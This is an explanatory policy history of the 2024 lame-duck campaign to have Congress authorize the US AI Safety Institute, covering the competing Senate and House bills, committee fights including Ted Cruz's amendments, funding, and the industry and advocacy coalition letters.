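# The 2024 Lame-Duck Campaign to Authorize the US AI Safety Institute

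## The AI Safety Institute in 2024 and what authorization would have changed

The US AI Safety Institute was a small government office that tested advanced AI models and wrote voluntary guidelines for the companies building them. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards and has no power to regulate. The department created the institute in November 2023, under President Joe Biden, without an act of Congress. In the autumn of 2024, a coalition of technology companies, universities and advocacy groups asked Congress to write it into law before the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025. Two bills to do so, S. 4178 in the Senate and H.R. 9497 in the House, had already cleared their committees, but neither became law.

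The coalition worried mainly that the institute might not last. When one administration creates an office on its own authority, the next can close it the same way.

### How the institute came into being

News reports usually traced the institute to an executive order. In *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*, published in the last weeks of the Congress, the Washington news outlet NOTUS wrote that Biden had created it "by an executive order." This referred to Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The Federal Register text of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) does not mention an AI Safety Institute.

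Biden's order assigned tasks to federal officials. Section 4.1 gave the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to produce guidelines for building safe AI systems. It also called for benchmarks to measure harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and for procedures for red-teaming, or structured attempts to find a system's flaws. The order named the new bodies Biden wanted. Section 12 established a White House AI Council, and section 4.3 told the secretary of homeland security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board.

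Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute two days later, on November 1, 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit*. The Commerce Department said in its press release, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), that it "will establish" the institute through NIST to support the responsibilities Biden had just assigned to the department. *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024), by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that took part in the campaign, attributes the institute's origin to an "agency-level administrative change." That is accurate, because the department created the institute at the president's direction while carrying out an order that did not mention it.

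The difference mattered because Donald Trump had promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal the order. Repeal would cancel the tasks the institute existed to help with, but it would not itself abolish the office. A new commerce secretary could close the institute even if the order stayed in force. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The institute continued to operate until that June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under another name.

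### What it did, and on how much money

Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named Elizabeth Kelly the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi its chief technology officer, as NIST announced in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. By the end of October 2024, the institute had a consortium of about 280 outside members and had published voluntary guidance on managing the risks of generative AI and of the most capable general-purpose models, according to the department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024).

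The institute needed companies' consent to test their models, because no law required them to take part. On August 29, 2024, it signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. Its staff would work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and would suggest safety improvements in collaboration with the British AI Safety Institute. Within two months, the staff had finished their first test of a model before its release. Biden's order did require developers of the most powerful systems to report their own safety test results to the Commerce Department, but that requirement rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilization.

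The White House's national security memorandum on AI, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), expanded the institute's duties again in October 2024. It made the institute the government's main point of contact with private developers for voluntary safety testing. The institute was to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, issue testing guidance to developers, set benchmarks for AI capabilities, and report its findings to the president's national security adviser and other agencies. This too was a presidential document, which Biden issued to meet a requirement in section 4.8 of his own executive order, and a successor could withdraw it without asking Congress.

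The institute had at most $10 million a year for this work. In March 2024 four senators, Todd Young, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Maria Cantwell, welcomed the sum in that year's spending bill as initial funding. They said it would pay for a joint research center, the consortium, and experts in red-teaming and capability evaluation (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024).

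Christopher Szakal, who ran NIST's program coordination office, told the agency's advisers in June that the institute's $10 million would come out of research funds that NIST already had. Szakal (2024), in *NIST Budget Update*, also showed that Congress had just cut those funds from $890 million to $857 million, so the institute could draw on little more than one percent of them. NIST's total budget fell by just over ten percent, from $1,627 million to $1,460 million.

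In May 2024, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, warned that without more money for the institute it would be "very, very tough moving forward," according to Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024). Biden's request for fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025) had included $47.7 million more for AI research, standards and testing, and NIST's *FY 2025* budget summary listed investment in the institute first among the uses. Congress instead extended the ten percent cut through fiscal 2025, according to a coalition letter that the advocacy group Public Knowledge (2025) published.

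Britain spent far more. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, puts the British institute's initial investment at over £100 million. That figure is not directly comparable to the American one, which was a yearly ceiling. More importantly, the British government had committed to maintain its institute's yearly funding until 2030, while the American institute depended on what Congress decided each year.

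### Authorizing and appropriating

Congress creates federal programs and funds them in separate steps. An authorizing law establishes an office or program and sets its duties, and an appropriations law provides the money, usually for one fiscal year. For NIST, the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee handle authorization, and the appropriations committees of the two chambers handle the budget. In the autumn of 2024, appropriators had let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute, but no act of Congress established it or set its duties.

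Authorization would have helped the institute most by making it harder to close. A cabinet secretary can close or reorganize an office that an earlier secretary created, but abolishing an office that a statute requires takes another act of Congress. The Center for AI Policy, which had a stake in the outcome, correctly warned on November 7, 2024, two days after the election, that the institute's scope could shift or disappear through "simple department-level action." Authorization would have given only partial protection, because an administration that dislikes a statutory office can still leave its posts empty, ask Congress for no money, or steer its staff toward the part of the mandate it prefers.

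Authorization would also have let Congress choose the institute's duties. In 2024 these came from an executive order and a memorandum, so the president could add to them or cancel them at will. A statute would have fixed a core of work that only Congress could change. It could also have set limits, which mattered to members who feared that a safety office would grow into a regulator. In the committee-approved text of S. 4178, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), the section on the institute is in a title headed "Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Standards, Metrics, Evaluation Tools, Testbeds, and International Cooperation."

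The third benefit, a better claim on future budgets, was real but weaker. House rules let a member object to spending on a purpose that no law authorizes, and appropriators find it easier to defend spending that a statute authorizes. But the House often waives that rule, and Congress funds many programs whose authorizations have lapsed. The institute had received its $10 million without any authorization.

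Authorization does not provide money, and neither bill came with dedicated funding, so neither would have paid for more testers. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the House's bipartisan AI task force, told NOTUS that "if it doesn't come with more money, it's just noise." But authorization would have given the institute protection against closure, which required no funding and was what the coalition wanted most urgently once Trump had won.

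### How a small bill becomes law at the end of a Congress

A bill that has cleared its committee can get a vote in the full chamber, but is not guaranteed one. The campaign for the institute came to a head in the lame-duck session, between the election on November 5, 2024 and the start of the new Congress on January 3, 2025. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then dies. Its sponsors can reintroduce it, but the legislative process starts over, often with different committee chairs.

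Senate floor time is scarce in the lame-duck weeks, and most minor bills pass by unanimous consent. The majority leader asks for consent, and if nobody objects, the bill passes in moments with no debate or recorded vote. Staff check for objections beforehand, so a single senator can block this route without speaking against the bill in public. The leader can still bring the bill to a vote, but that requires sixty votes to end debate, often once on whether to take up the bill and again on the bill itself, and it can use up most of a week.

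Sponsors of small bills try to attach their text to a must-pass bill, one that Congress can hardly let fail. There were two in December 2024. One was the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2025, the annual defense policy bill, which Congress had passed every year for more than six decades. The other was a continuing resolution, a temporary spending law to keep the government open after the existing one ran out on December 20. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the House bill, told NOTUS that at least part of it would move, whether "through the NDAA or stand-alone or through another vehicle."

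As a standalone bill, S. 4178 needed unanimous consent to pass the Senate without taking up several days of floor time. If one senator objected, the majority leader would have to decide whether to spend that time in December on a bill for an office with a $10 million budget. If the bill passed, House leaders could call it up under suspension of the rules, a shortcut for bills with broad support that limits debate to forty minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. If the House changed the text or passed its own version, the Senate would have to approve the new text before the bill could go to the president.

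If the sponsors could get the same text into the defense bill, members would vote on it as part of that bill, and few would vote down the whole bill to keep a testing office at NIST out of law. The negotiators who write the final defense bill come from the armed services committees. By custom, they accept an unrelated provision only when the senior Democrat and the senior Republican on each committee responsible for the subject agree. For the institute, those were the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee. The party leaders of the two chambers and the senior appropriators controlled what went into the continuing resolution. On either route, the institute's supporters no longer had to satisfy all one hundred senators, but they did need the agreement of a few people who could refuse in private, weeks before any vote.

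## April to September 2024: two bills clear their committees

Senator Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, introduced the Senate bill on April 18, 2024, with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. When the Senate printed the committee-approved text in December, the bill had nine sponsors: four Democrats, four Republicans and Kyrsten Sinema, an Arizona independent. One of them was Chuck Schumer, who as majority leader decided what came to the Senate floor.

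Representative Obernolte introduced the House bill almost five months later, on September 9. In the meantime, House Republican leaders said what kind of AI bill they would oppose, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on Cantwell's committee, tried to strike the institute from her bill.

### House Republican leaders set limits

In June, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise met with Republican committee chairs and the Republican members of the House AI task force. A person in the room told Axios that House Republicans would not support bills that set up agencies, required licenses, funded research and development, or burdened new developers. The members also opposed Biden's executive order and the AI roadmap that Schumer's bipartisan working group had published a month earlier, which called for $32 billion a year for nondefense AI work.

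Taken literally, these conditions ruled out S. 4178, which would write a new body into law and give it research to do. But only one unnamed attendee described a flat refusal to fund research. On the record, Scalise was less sweeping, telling Fox News that he opposed a "new regulatory structure" and spending billions of dollars on what companies already did, but was willing to look at "problems and gaps in the law." Obernolte, who co-chaired the task force, said Scalise had made his position clear on universal licensing, new federal agencies and new bureaucracy. He also said he had a "short list" of "easy, basic bills" that he would discuss with Scalise and thought the House could finish that year.

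Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who co-chaired the task force with Obernolte, told Axios he was surprised at "how unfamiliar Majority Leader Scalise is" with its work. Lieu said the members of both parties agreed on encouraging innovation while reducing AI's potential for harm, and were doing what Speaker Mike Johnson had asked.

Young told Axios that he and Scalise were "actually in agreement" on "no new bureaucratic agency, no heavy-handed licensing regime," and that everything with a chance of moving in the Senate that year fit Scalise's views. His spokesperson said that S. 4178 and the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers access to computing power, "don't authorize new funds," and called them "base hits."

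Young had a reasonable case, since the institute already existed inside NIST, it could not license anyone, and his bill gave it no budget. But his argument depended on House leaders accepting that putting an existing office into law was different from creating a new one, and Scalise had not said he did. Some Senate Republicans sided with Scalise. A spokesperson for Mike Lee of Utah, who ran a conservative AI working group, said Scalise was right to resist "rushed, no doubt heavy-handed regulations."

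### The Senate committee and Cruz's amendments

Cantwell's committee had planned to take up S. 4178 in May but pulled it from the agenda, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). The committee then postponed the session several more times. An industry source told Axios that by late July Cruz had filed dozens of amendments, enough to take up hours of the committee's time, and that he and Cantwell were negotiating which bills to include and how to change them.

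On July 29, two days before the vote, more than 45 organizations wrote to the committee's leaders in support of the institute. The signers, who included OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, warned that without such a body the United States risked "ceding leadership to other countries," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. The committee also announced two new cosponsors, Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, and Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat. In October, a similar coalition wrote to the leaders of Congress.

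One of Cruz's amendments would have replaced the whole bill. According to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024), it would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on the AI regulations in Biden's executive order, the White House's earlier AI Bill of Rights, and any similar documents. It would also have required Congress to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department. The amendment had no cosponsors on the eve of the session, and the committee did not adopt it.

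Cruz had more Republican support than that suggests. He also offered an amendment to bar the president from regulating AI without explicit authority from Congress, and tried to remove the section establishing the institute. DLA Piper reported that the committee defeated the Republican amendments mostly along party lines, so other Republicans must have voted for at least some of them. Cruz's attempt to remove the institute from the bill came more than three months before the election.

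He did so on two grounds. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI* reproduces his prepared remarks, in which he accused AI companies of exaggerating the dangers of their products, placing former employees in government, and then applauding the resulting bureaucracy. He called this regulatory capture and asked for legislation that was "incremental and targeted." He also told the committee that the bill took the powers Biden's order had given NIST and used them to codify "a radical AI Safety Institute," according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

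Cruz won one substantial change. Section 304 of the approved bill would have given the president seven days to issue a directive barring federal agencies from promoting any of thirteen listed ideas. MeriTalk cited the general ones, such as the idea that one race or sex is superior to another or that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, pointed to the items about AI, which would have mattered more to NIST. These would have barred agencies from recommending that developers design systems "in an equitable way" to prevent disparate impacts, or assess such impacts before releasing a product. The ban would have covered NIST's own guidance on bias.

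Transformer reported that several of Cruz's amendments passed, while MeriTalk counted "at least one." Section 305 may have been a second. It would have required federal agencies to certify that outside fellows and contractors working on AI did not perform "inherently governmental functions," and inspectors general to audit the use of such fellows every year, including who paid them. The section fits Cruz's complaint about industry employees in government, but published bills do not record who proposed each section.

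Cantwell and Young had themselves narrowed the bill before the vote. Their April text would have had the institute carry out regular capability evaluations and develop guidelines for tracking incidents in which AI caused harm and for keeping AI systems from violating privacy and other rights. It would also have let the institute's director accept private gifts. The substitute they brought to the committee in July dropped all of these provisions and replaced "safe development" with "reliable and secure development." It also cut the time NIST would have to set up the institute from one year to 90 days.

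On July 31 the committee approved the amended bill, S. 4178, by voice vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024), so there is no record of how many senators opposed it. That number mattered because the bill would need unanimous consent on the floor. The same session included a recorded vote of 19 to 7 on the CREATE AI Act, which shows that some members were willing to oppose an AI research bill by name.

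### The House committee

Obernolte and Lieu introduced H.R. 9497 with Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, and Zoe Lofgren of California, its senior Democrat. The committee approved the bill by voice vote two days later, on September 11, along with eight other bills. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Center for AI Policy among the bill's endorsers.

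The only dissent that day came from Democrats who wanted a stronger bill, according to DLA Piper's *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024). Lofgren, though a cosponsor, said the bill "significantly underfunds" NIST's work. She was also disappointed that it renamed the institute, which she thought would cause confusion at home and abroad. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, offered an amendment to delete the $10 million authorization, arguing that Britain and Canada were spending far more on their institutes. She proposed no other figure. Lucas replied that the sum matched the institute's 2024 level and that he did not want to "hand over a blank check," but he was open to discussing the amount. Stevens withdrew the amendment after the discussion.

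The cosponsors mattered because the senior members of both committees would have to agree to any authorization in the defense bill. Lucas and Lofgren had cosponsored the House bill, and Cantwell had written the Senate one. Of the four, only Cruz had opposed authorizing the institute.

### What negotiators had to reconcile

The comparison below uses the House bill as introduced, from the U.S. Congress' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), and the Senate bill as the Commerce Committee approved it. The Science Committee amended the House bill before approving it, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*. The approved version, as described in the Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024), kept the main provisions on the center, consortium, funding level and hiring.

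| | Senate bill (S. 4178) | House bill (H.R. 9497) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Duty to establish it | NIST's director must do so within 90 days | NIST's director must do so if Congress provides money; no deadline |
| Mission | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems | Advance the measurement of AI reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety |
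| Testing | Assess systems using public or volunteered information; support red-teaming | Evaluate and benchmark the capabilities and limitations of AI over time |
| Other work | Tools against attacks on AI models; guidelines for detecting and labeling synthetic content | Support for federal agencies managing AI risks; scenarios that threaten economic or national security |
| Standards | Voluntary | Voluntary |
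| Enforcement power | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| Company data | Companies volunteer it; material they mark confidential stays within the institute and is exempt from freedom-of-information requests | Companies volunteer it; no federal, state, local or tribal agency may use it to regulate the company that supplied it |
| Consortium | Consultation every quarter; yearly report to Congress | One report to Congress within two years |
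| Expiry | None for the institute; seven years for the testbeds | Six years for the center and consortium |
| Money | No sum for the institute | $10 million for fiscal 2025 |

The two bills agreed on the point that had most worried Republicans. Both would have let companies decide whether to take part, kept NIST's standards voluntary, and given the agency no enforcement power. Their data provisions differed but did not conflict, so a final text could have included both.

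The bills differed more in how well they would protect the institute from closure, which the coalition feared. The Senate bill's protections were considerably stronger. It required NIST to set up the institute by a fixed date and gave it no end date. The House bill made the duty "subject to the availability of appropriations," so an administration and a Congress that opposed the center could leave it unfunded, and the whole provision would lapse after six years.

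Each name had a political drawback. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group on AI risk, preferred the Senate's name in its November *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) because other countries called their equivalent bodies AI safety institutes. Lofgren shared that concern. But the House name suited Republicans who wanted to promote the industry, because it emphasized "advancement" and dropped "safety," a word Cruz had paired with "radical."

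The Future of Life Institute also objected to the Senate bill's limits on China. That bill would have excluded China from the standards alliances it promoted until the US trade representative found that China had met its World Trade Organization commitments. The House bill referred only to cooperation with "allies and partners." The group thought the Senate's restriction could hinder technical cooperation on safety, and preferred to let the AI Safety Institute's director decide when talks with China were worthwhile.

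The group's staffing comparison is misleading. It lists 15 staff members for the House bill and 30 for the Senate bill, but those figures are caps on a special authority that lets NIST hire technical experts outside the normal process. Neither bill limited ordinary hiring. The Senate bill would have raised the cap from 15 to 30 and extended the authority to the end of 2035, while the House bill would have kept the cap at 15 and extended the authority from 2027 to 2029.

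The difference in scope was probably the hardest to settle. The House bill dealt with one center and its consortium. The Senate bill also covered testbeds run with the Energy Department's national laboratories, government datasets for training AI, prize competitions, a nonprofit foundation to support NIST, and Cruz's directive on race and sex. The testbed program would have reported to the Senate's energy committee as well as to the commerce and science committees, so more committee leaders would probably have had to agree to putting it in the defense bill. Negotiators could have avoided much of this by starting from the House text, but they would have had to drop the section Cruz had won in July.

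### The money in the two bills

Press reports that the bills carried no dedicated funding are right about the Senate bill but only partly right about the House bill. In its December 6 table for the Senate committee, the Congressional Budget Office mentioned only one sum in S. 4178, between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year from 2025 through 2027 to set up the nonprofit foundation. NIST would have transferred that money from amounts already authorized by an earlier law, which confirms what Young's spokesperson said in June.

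The House bill, H.R. 9497, did specify a sum, authorizing $10 million for NIST to establish the center and consortium. The Congressional Budget Office sent its estimate on December 18, the same day Cantwell's committee formally reported S. 4178 to the Senate. The office found that the House bill would not affect direct spending or revenues, but did not estimate how or when NIST would spend the $10 million.

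In practice the difference was small. Appropriators would still have had to provide the $10 million, which only matched what they already let NIST spend on the institute. The bill set no amount for the years after fiscal 2025. Stevens's amendment would have removed the $10 million, leaving the House bill, like the Senate's, with no sum for the institute.

### The route through the lame-duck session

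Few people following the bills expected either chamber to vote on them before the election. The committee approved S. 4178 just before the Senate's August recess. The law firm Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) judged that this timing made passage unlikely in that Congress, but noted that Schumer thought bills on election deepfakes might be attached to the September spending bill, and other AI measures to the defense bill in December. Tony Samp, DLA Piper's head of AI policy, was more hopeful in Axios' *Senate Commerce approves AI and telecom bills* (2024), describing November and December as having "always been the window for eventual compromise on AI legislation."

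The House committee acted on September 11, less than three weeks before members went home to campaign. DLA Piper wrote that the House bills faced an uncertain future because of the calendar, "not because they are controversial," and that they could be attached to the defense bill or a year-end spending package. In December the Congressional Budget Office still listed both bills as awaiting action after committee approval.

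## October 2024: the joint letter to congressional leaders

On October 21, 2024, fifteen days before the election, 66 companies, trade associations, nonprofits and universities wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress, asking them to authorize the AI Safety Institute before the end of the year. Two organizations led the effort, as they had in July: the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for technology companies, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies for safeguards on new technologies. They published the letter the next day, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute* (2024).

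Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who led Americans for Responsible Innovation, called authorization "an easy, bipartisan step" that Congress could take at once. Jason Oxman, ITI's president, said it would keep the United States from getting "left behind in the global AI race," as Americans for Responsible Innovation reported. Both bills did have sponsors from both parties, but authorization was not easy, because Cruz had tried to remove the institute from the Senate bill in July and Scalise had not said he would accept a statute for it.

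The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a signer that represents nearly 400 companies, sent the same leaders its own letter on October 29. In SIIA's *Congressional AI Priorities in the 118th Congress* (2024), its president, Chris Mohr, acknowledged "concerns" in Congress about authorizing such a body.

### Why the letter went to party leaders

The signers addressed the letter to House Speaker Mike Johnson, House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and Senate Minority Leader Mitch McConnell. The July letter had gone to the senior members of the two committees. With both bills out of committee, the institute's supporters needed a common text and a larger bill to attach it to, and party leaders could press the negotiators for both.

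Schumer needed the least persuading because he had cosponsored S. 4178. Johnson mattered more because nothing could pass the House without his cooperation, and his deputy, Scalise, had set out the limits on AI bills in June. McConnell had announced in February that he would step down as Republican leader after the election, so he had little time left to make commitments.

Neither Scalise nor Cruz was among the recipients. Cruz had received the July letter, and supporters would still need his agreement to get the measure into the defense bill. The October signers did not answer his complaint that a safety office would serve the largest AI companies. They may have hoped that party leaders would overrule or persuade him, but a letter signed by Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI was unlikely to change his mind.

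### What the signers asked for

In four short paragraphs, the signers named both bills without preferring either and urged the two chambers to "come together on final legislation" that would establish the institute in law and provide its resources. They described an institute focused on research and on testing AI systems for resilience and safety before companies release them.

That described the institute's job more plainly than either bill did. In its November comparison, the Future of Life Institute criticized both bills for wording the testing role indirectly. The Senate bill, for example, had the institute "supporting" red-teaming and "coordinating" on testbeds. The group thought it important that government staff be able to run tests themselves. The October signers asked for what the institute had already arranged with OpenAI and Anthropic in August.

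The 66 organizations that signed the letter took no position on the disputes between the bills: whether the institute should expire after six years, whether regulators could use the information companies gave it, and what to do with the section on race and sex that Cruz had won. They called it the AI Safety Institute, as the Senate bill did, but did not argue for the name. Leaving these matters out made it easier for the organizations to sign, but it did not help the leaders settle them.

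The signers presented the institute as a matter of innovation, competitiveness and national security, the language most likely to appeal to Johnson and McConnell. They did not mention Biden's executive order, the coming election or any particular danger from AI.

Some signers also cared about other parts of the Senate bill. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that signed both joint letters, had endorsed S. 4178 a week after its introduction. Its *Letter in Support of the "The Future of AI Innovation Act"* (2024) praised the bill's testbeds, prize competitions and public datasets as well as the institute.

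### How well the arguments held up

The signers began by pointing out that the institute's work was already under way. But the institute had done that work without a statute, so a leader short of floor time might reasonably conclude that Congress could wait until 2025. The best argument against waiting was that the next commerce secretary could close the institute. The signers only hinted at this when they wrote that a law would give NIST "certainty."

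They also pointed out that other countries were establishing AI safety institutes. The Center for AI Policy compared the American institute with those of Britain, the European Union, Canada and Singapore, and found that the United States had announced the least funding. That comparison is a better argument for a larger budget than for a statute. Britain's far better funded institute was an office within a government department, and no act of Parliament had established it. The American institute, also without a statute, was helping to form an international network of such institutes.

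The signers claimed that the United States risked "letting other countries write the rules for this powerful technology." The European Union had already written binding rules. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and covers American companies that sell AI systems in Europe. An American office limited to voluntary standards could not change that.

The claim makes more sense for technical standards, the agreed methods by which companies measure and test products. International bodies write these largely by consensus, and experts have an advantage if they bring methods they have already tried. TechNet, an association of technology executives that had signed the joint letter, made this narrower argument ten days later, writing that authorization would leave NIST's measurement experts "well-positioned" to promote American standards abroad. A statute would have made those experts more likely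 to keep their jobs long enough to influence the standards bodies, though it would not have given them any new role there.

The last argument was that NIST needed certainty and resources. Authorization would have provided some certainty, and the Senate bill would have provided more of it than the House bill.

The signers made a much weaker case for resources. They asked for "necessary resources" but gave no figure, and neither bill would have raised the institute's budget. In April, more than 80 groups, including several of the signers, had asked congressional appropriators to fund NIST's full request for AI work, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024), which led that effort with Americans for Responsible Innovation, Public Knowledge and others. On October 29, SIIA told the congressional leaders that without more money the United States would increasingly rely on the British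 institute.

### Who signed

The table sorts the signers of both letters by what they mainly do. Some could go in more than one group, such as the Berkeley center, a university body that studies AI safety.

| Group | July | October | Who signed in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies building general-purpose AI models | 6 | 8 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Chip and hardware companies | 1 | 12 | AMD, Cisco, GlobalFoundries, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel, Juniper Networks, Keysight Technologies, Lenovo, Micron, Motorola Solutions, Samsung Electronics America, Schneider Electric |
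| Defense contractors | 1 | 3 | General Dynamics Information Technology, Lockheed Martin, Palantir |
| Other companies and investors | 12 | 15 | A.Capital, Accenture, Autodesk, Canva, Clarifai, GitHub, Hugging Face, Indeed, Intuit, Leela AI, Nielsen, Palo Alto Networks, Salesforce, SV Angel, Trustible |
| Trade associations | 3 | 7 | BSA, Consumer Technology Association, Information Technology Industry Council, Internet Works, National Retail Federation, SIIA, TechNet |
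| AI-safety and AI-policy advocates | 9 | 7 | AI Policy Institute, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Center for AI Policy, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, CivAI, Encode Justice, FAR AI |
| Universities, their research centers and learned societies | 7 | 4 | Capitol Technology University, Carnegie Mellon University, Drexel University, UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| Other nonprofits | 10 | 10 | Common Crawl Foundation, EleutherAI, FAIR Institute, Federation of American Scientists, Inclusive Abundance Action, Institute for Progress, ITIF Center for Data Innovation, Public Knowledge, SeedAI, Thorn |
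| **Total** | **49** | **66** | |

Between July and October the coalition grew mainly by adding businesses. Companies and trade associations made up 23 of the 49 signers in July and 45 of the 66 in October. Thirty-eight organizations signed both letters, 11 signed only the July letter and 28 signed only the October letter. All but two of those 28 were companies or trade associations, including Anthropic and Google, which had endorsed the House bill in September, and eleven chip and hardware companies.

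Most of the hardware companies do not build the advanced models the institute tested, but they had a stake in technical standards and in customers trusting AI enough to buy the machines it runs on. Lockheed Martin and General Dynamics sell to the Pentagon, and members of the armed services committees know them well, so their support could help get the measure into the defense bill. Neither company appears to have explained publicly why it signed.

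Only four academic bodies signed the letter, about six percent of the list, although the campaign's leaders advertised "companies, non-profits, and universities." Seven had signed the July letter, including an ethics center at Duquesne University and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading society of AI researchers. Neither Stanford nor the Massachusetts Institute of Technology signed either letter. University researchers probably had more to gain from the CREATE AI Act, which would have given them computing power and was competing for Congress's time in the same few weeks.

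The Future of Life Institute signed in July but not in October, though its November comparison of the bills shows that it had not turned against authorization. Apple, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI did not sign in either month. Nvidia's absence stands out because its rivals AMD and Intel signed. A missing name is poor evidence of opposition, however, since a company may leave such letters to its trade association.

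No labor union or major civil-rights organization signed either. Civil-rights groups had a reason to hesitate, because S. 4178 still contained Cruz's section on race and sex.

### Why companies wanted a body that tests their products

Both bills would have kept the institute's testing voluntary, so companies had little to fear from it. OpenAI endorsed S. 4178 in the summer, and Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, wrote that the company had "consistently supported the mission of the institute," IT Brief New Zealand reported.

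Companies would also have helped write the standards through the institute's consortium. Once international bodies adopted an American standard, the companies that had helped write it would have fewer changes to make to their products.

A credible government standard would also help them sell. July's signers had argued that the institute's work would assist in "de-risking adoption of AI technologies" (quoted in Gastfriend, 2024, *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*). This helps explain why the National Retail Federation signed twice. Its members mostly buy AI products, and few of them can test an AI system themselves.

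SIIA also backed the institute because it wanted one federal office to be the "primary liaison" with developers of the most advanced models and to coordinate the advice they received from national security agencies. It hoped the institute would make stricter measures unnecessary. In the same letter, Mohr opposed the ENFORCE Act, a House bill on export controls that SIIA feared would subject AI models to licensing, and asked Congress to give the institute time to develop "a more nuanced approach."

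This partly supports Cruz's charge of regulatory capture, because some companies did want a friendly federal office instead of binding rules. But Cruz also warned that a new bureaucracy would suit big companies, and neither bill gave the institute any enforcement power it could use against smaller ones. The signers also included Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which promote openly available models and would have been among the first harmed by rules written to protect OpenAI or Google.

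### TechNet, OpenAI and state laws

The main rules companies wanted to avoid in 2024 came from the states. That summer California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most powerful models to adopt safety protocols. On August 21, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener opposing the bill (OpenAI, 2024). He argued that states competing for scarce experts would weaken the federal government's ability to manage threats such as biological weapons. He named the AI Safety Institute among the offices that should handle such threats and cited OpenAI's endorsement of S. 4178 as evidence that Congress was acting.

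Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill," according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Kwon's letter objected to the role the bill gave state agencies, but most of the letter dealt with which level of government should regulate. Lofgren, a cosponsor of H.R. 9497, had also written to Wiener to oppose SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed at the end of September.

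After the veto, the trade associations worried about what the states would do next. SIIA told the congressional leaders that authorizing the institute was essential partly to "preempt state legislation" that might bring onerous regulation and liability. Neither bill would have preempted state law in the legal sense of overriding it. SIIA probably meant that legislators in California and elsewhere would see less need to act if a federal body already existed. The only provision aimed at state regulators, in the House bill, would have barred them from using a company's information from the center to regulate that company.

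On October 31, TechNet (2024) asked the same four leaders for more, starting with "full federal preemption" of state AI laws. TechNet had counted 69 state AI bills in 2023 and was tracking 473 by the end of October 2024. It argued that conflicting rules would hurt small companies most, because they lack the lawyers to comply with them.

TechNet discussed the institute in its letter only after sections on preemption, consistent definitions and government data. It endorsed both S. 4178 and H.R. 9497, and asked that the institute concentrate on "advancing measurement science for assessing AI models." That wording is close to the mission the House bill gave its center, and narrower than the pre-release testing that TechNet and the other signers had asked for on October 21. According to TechNet's announcement of the letter, its president, Linda Moore, urged Congress to act before the session ended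 and to reduce "unnecessary regulatory burdens."

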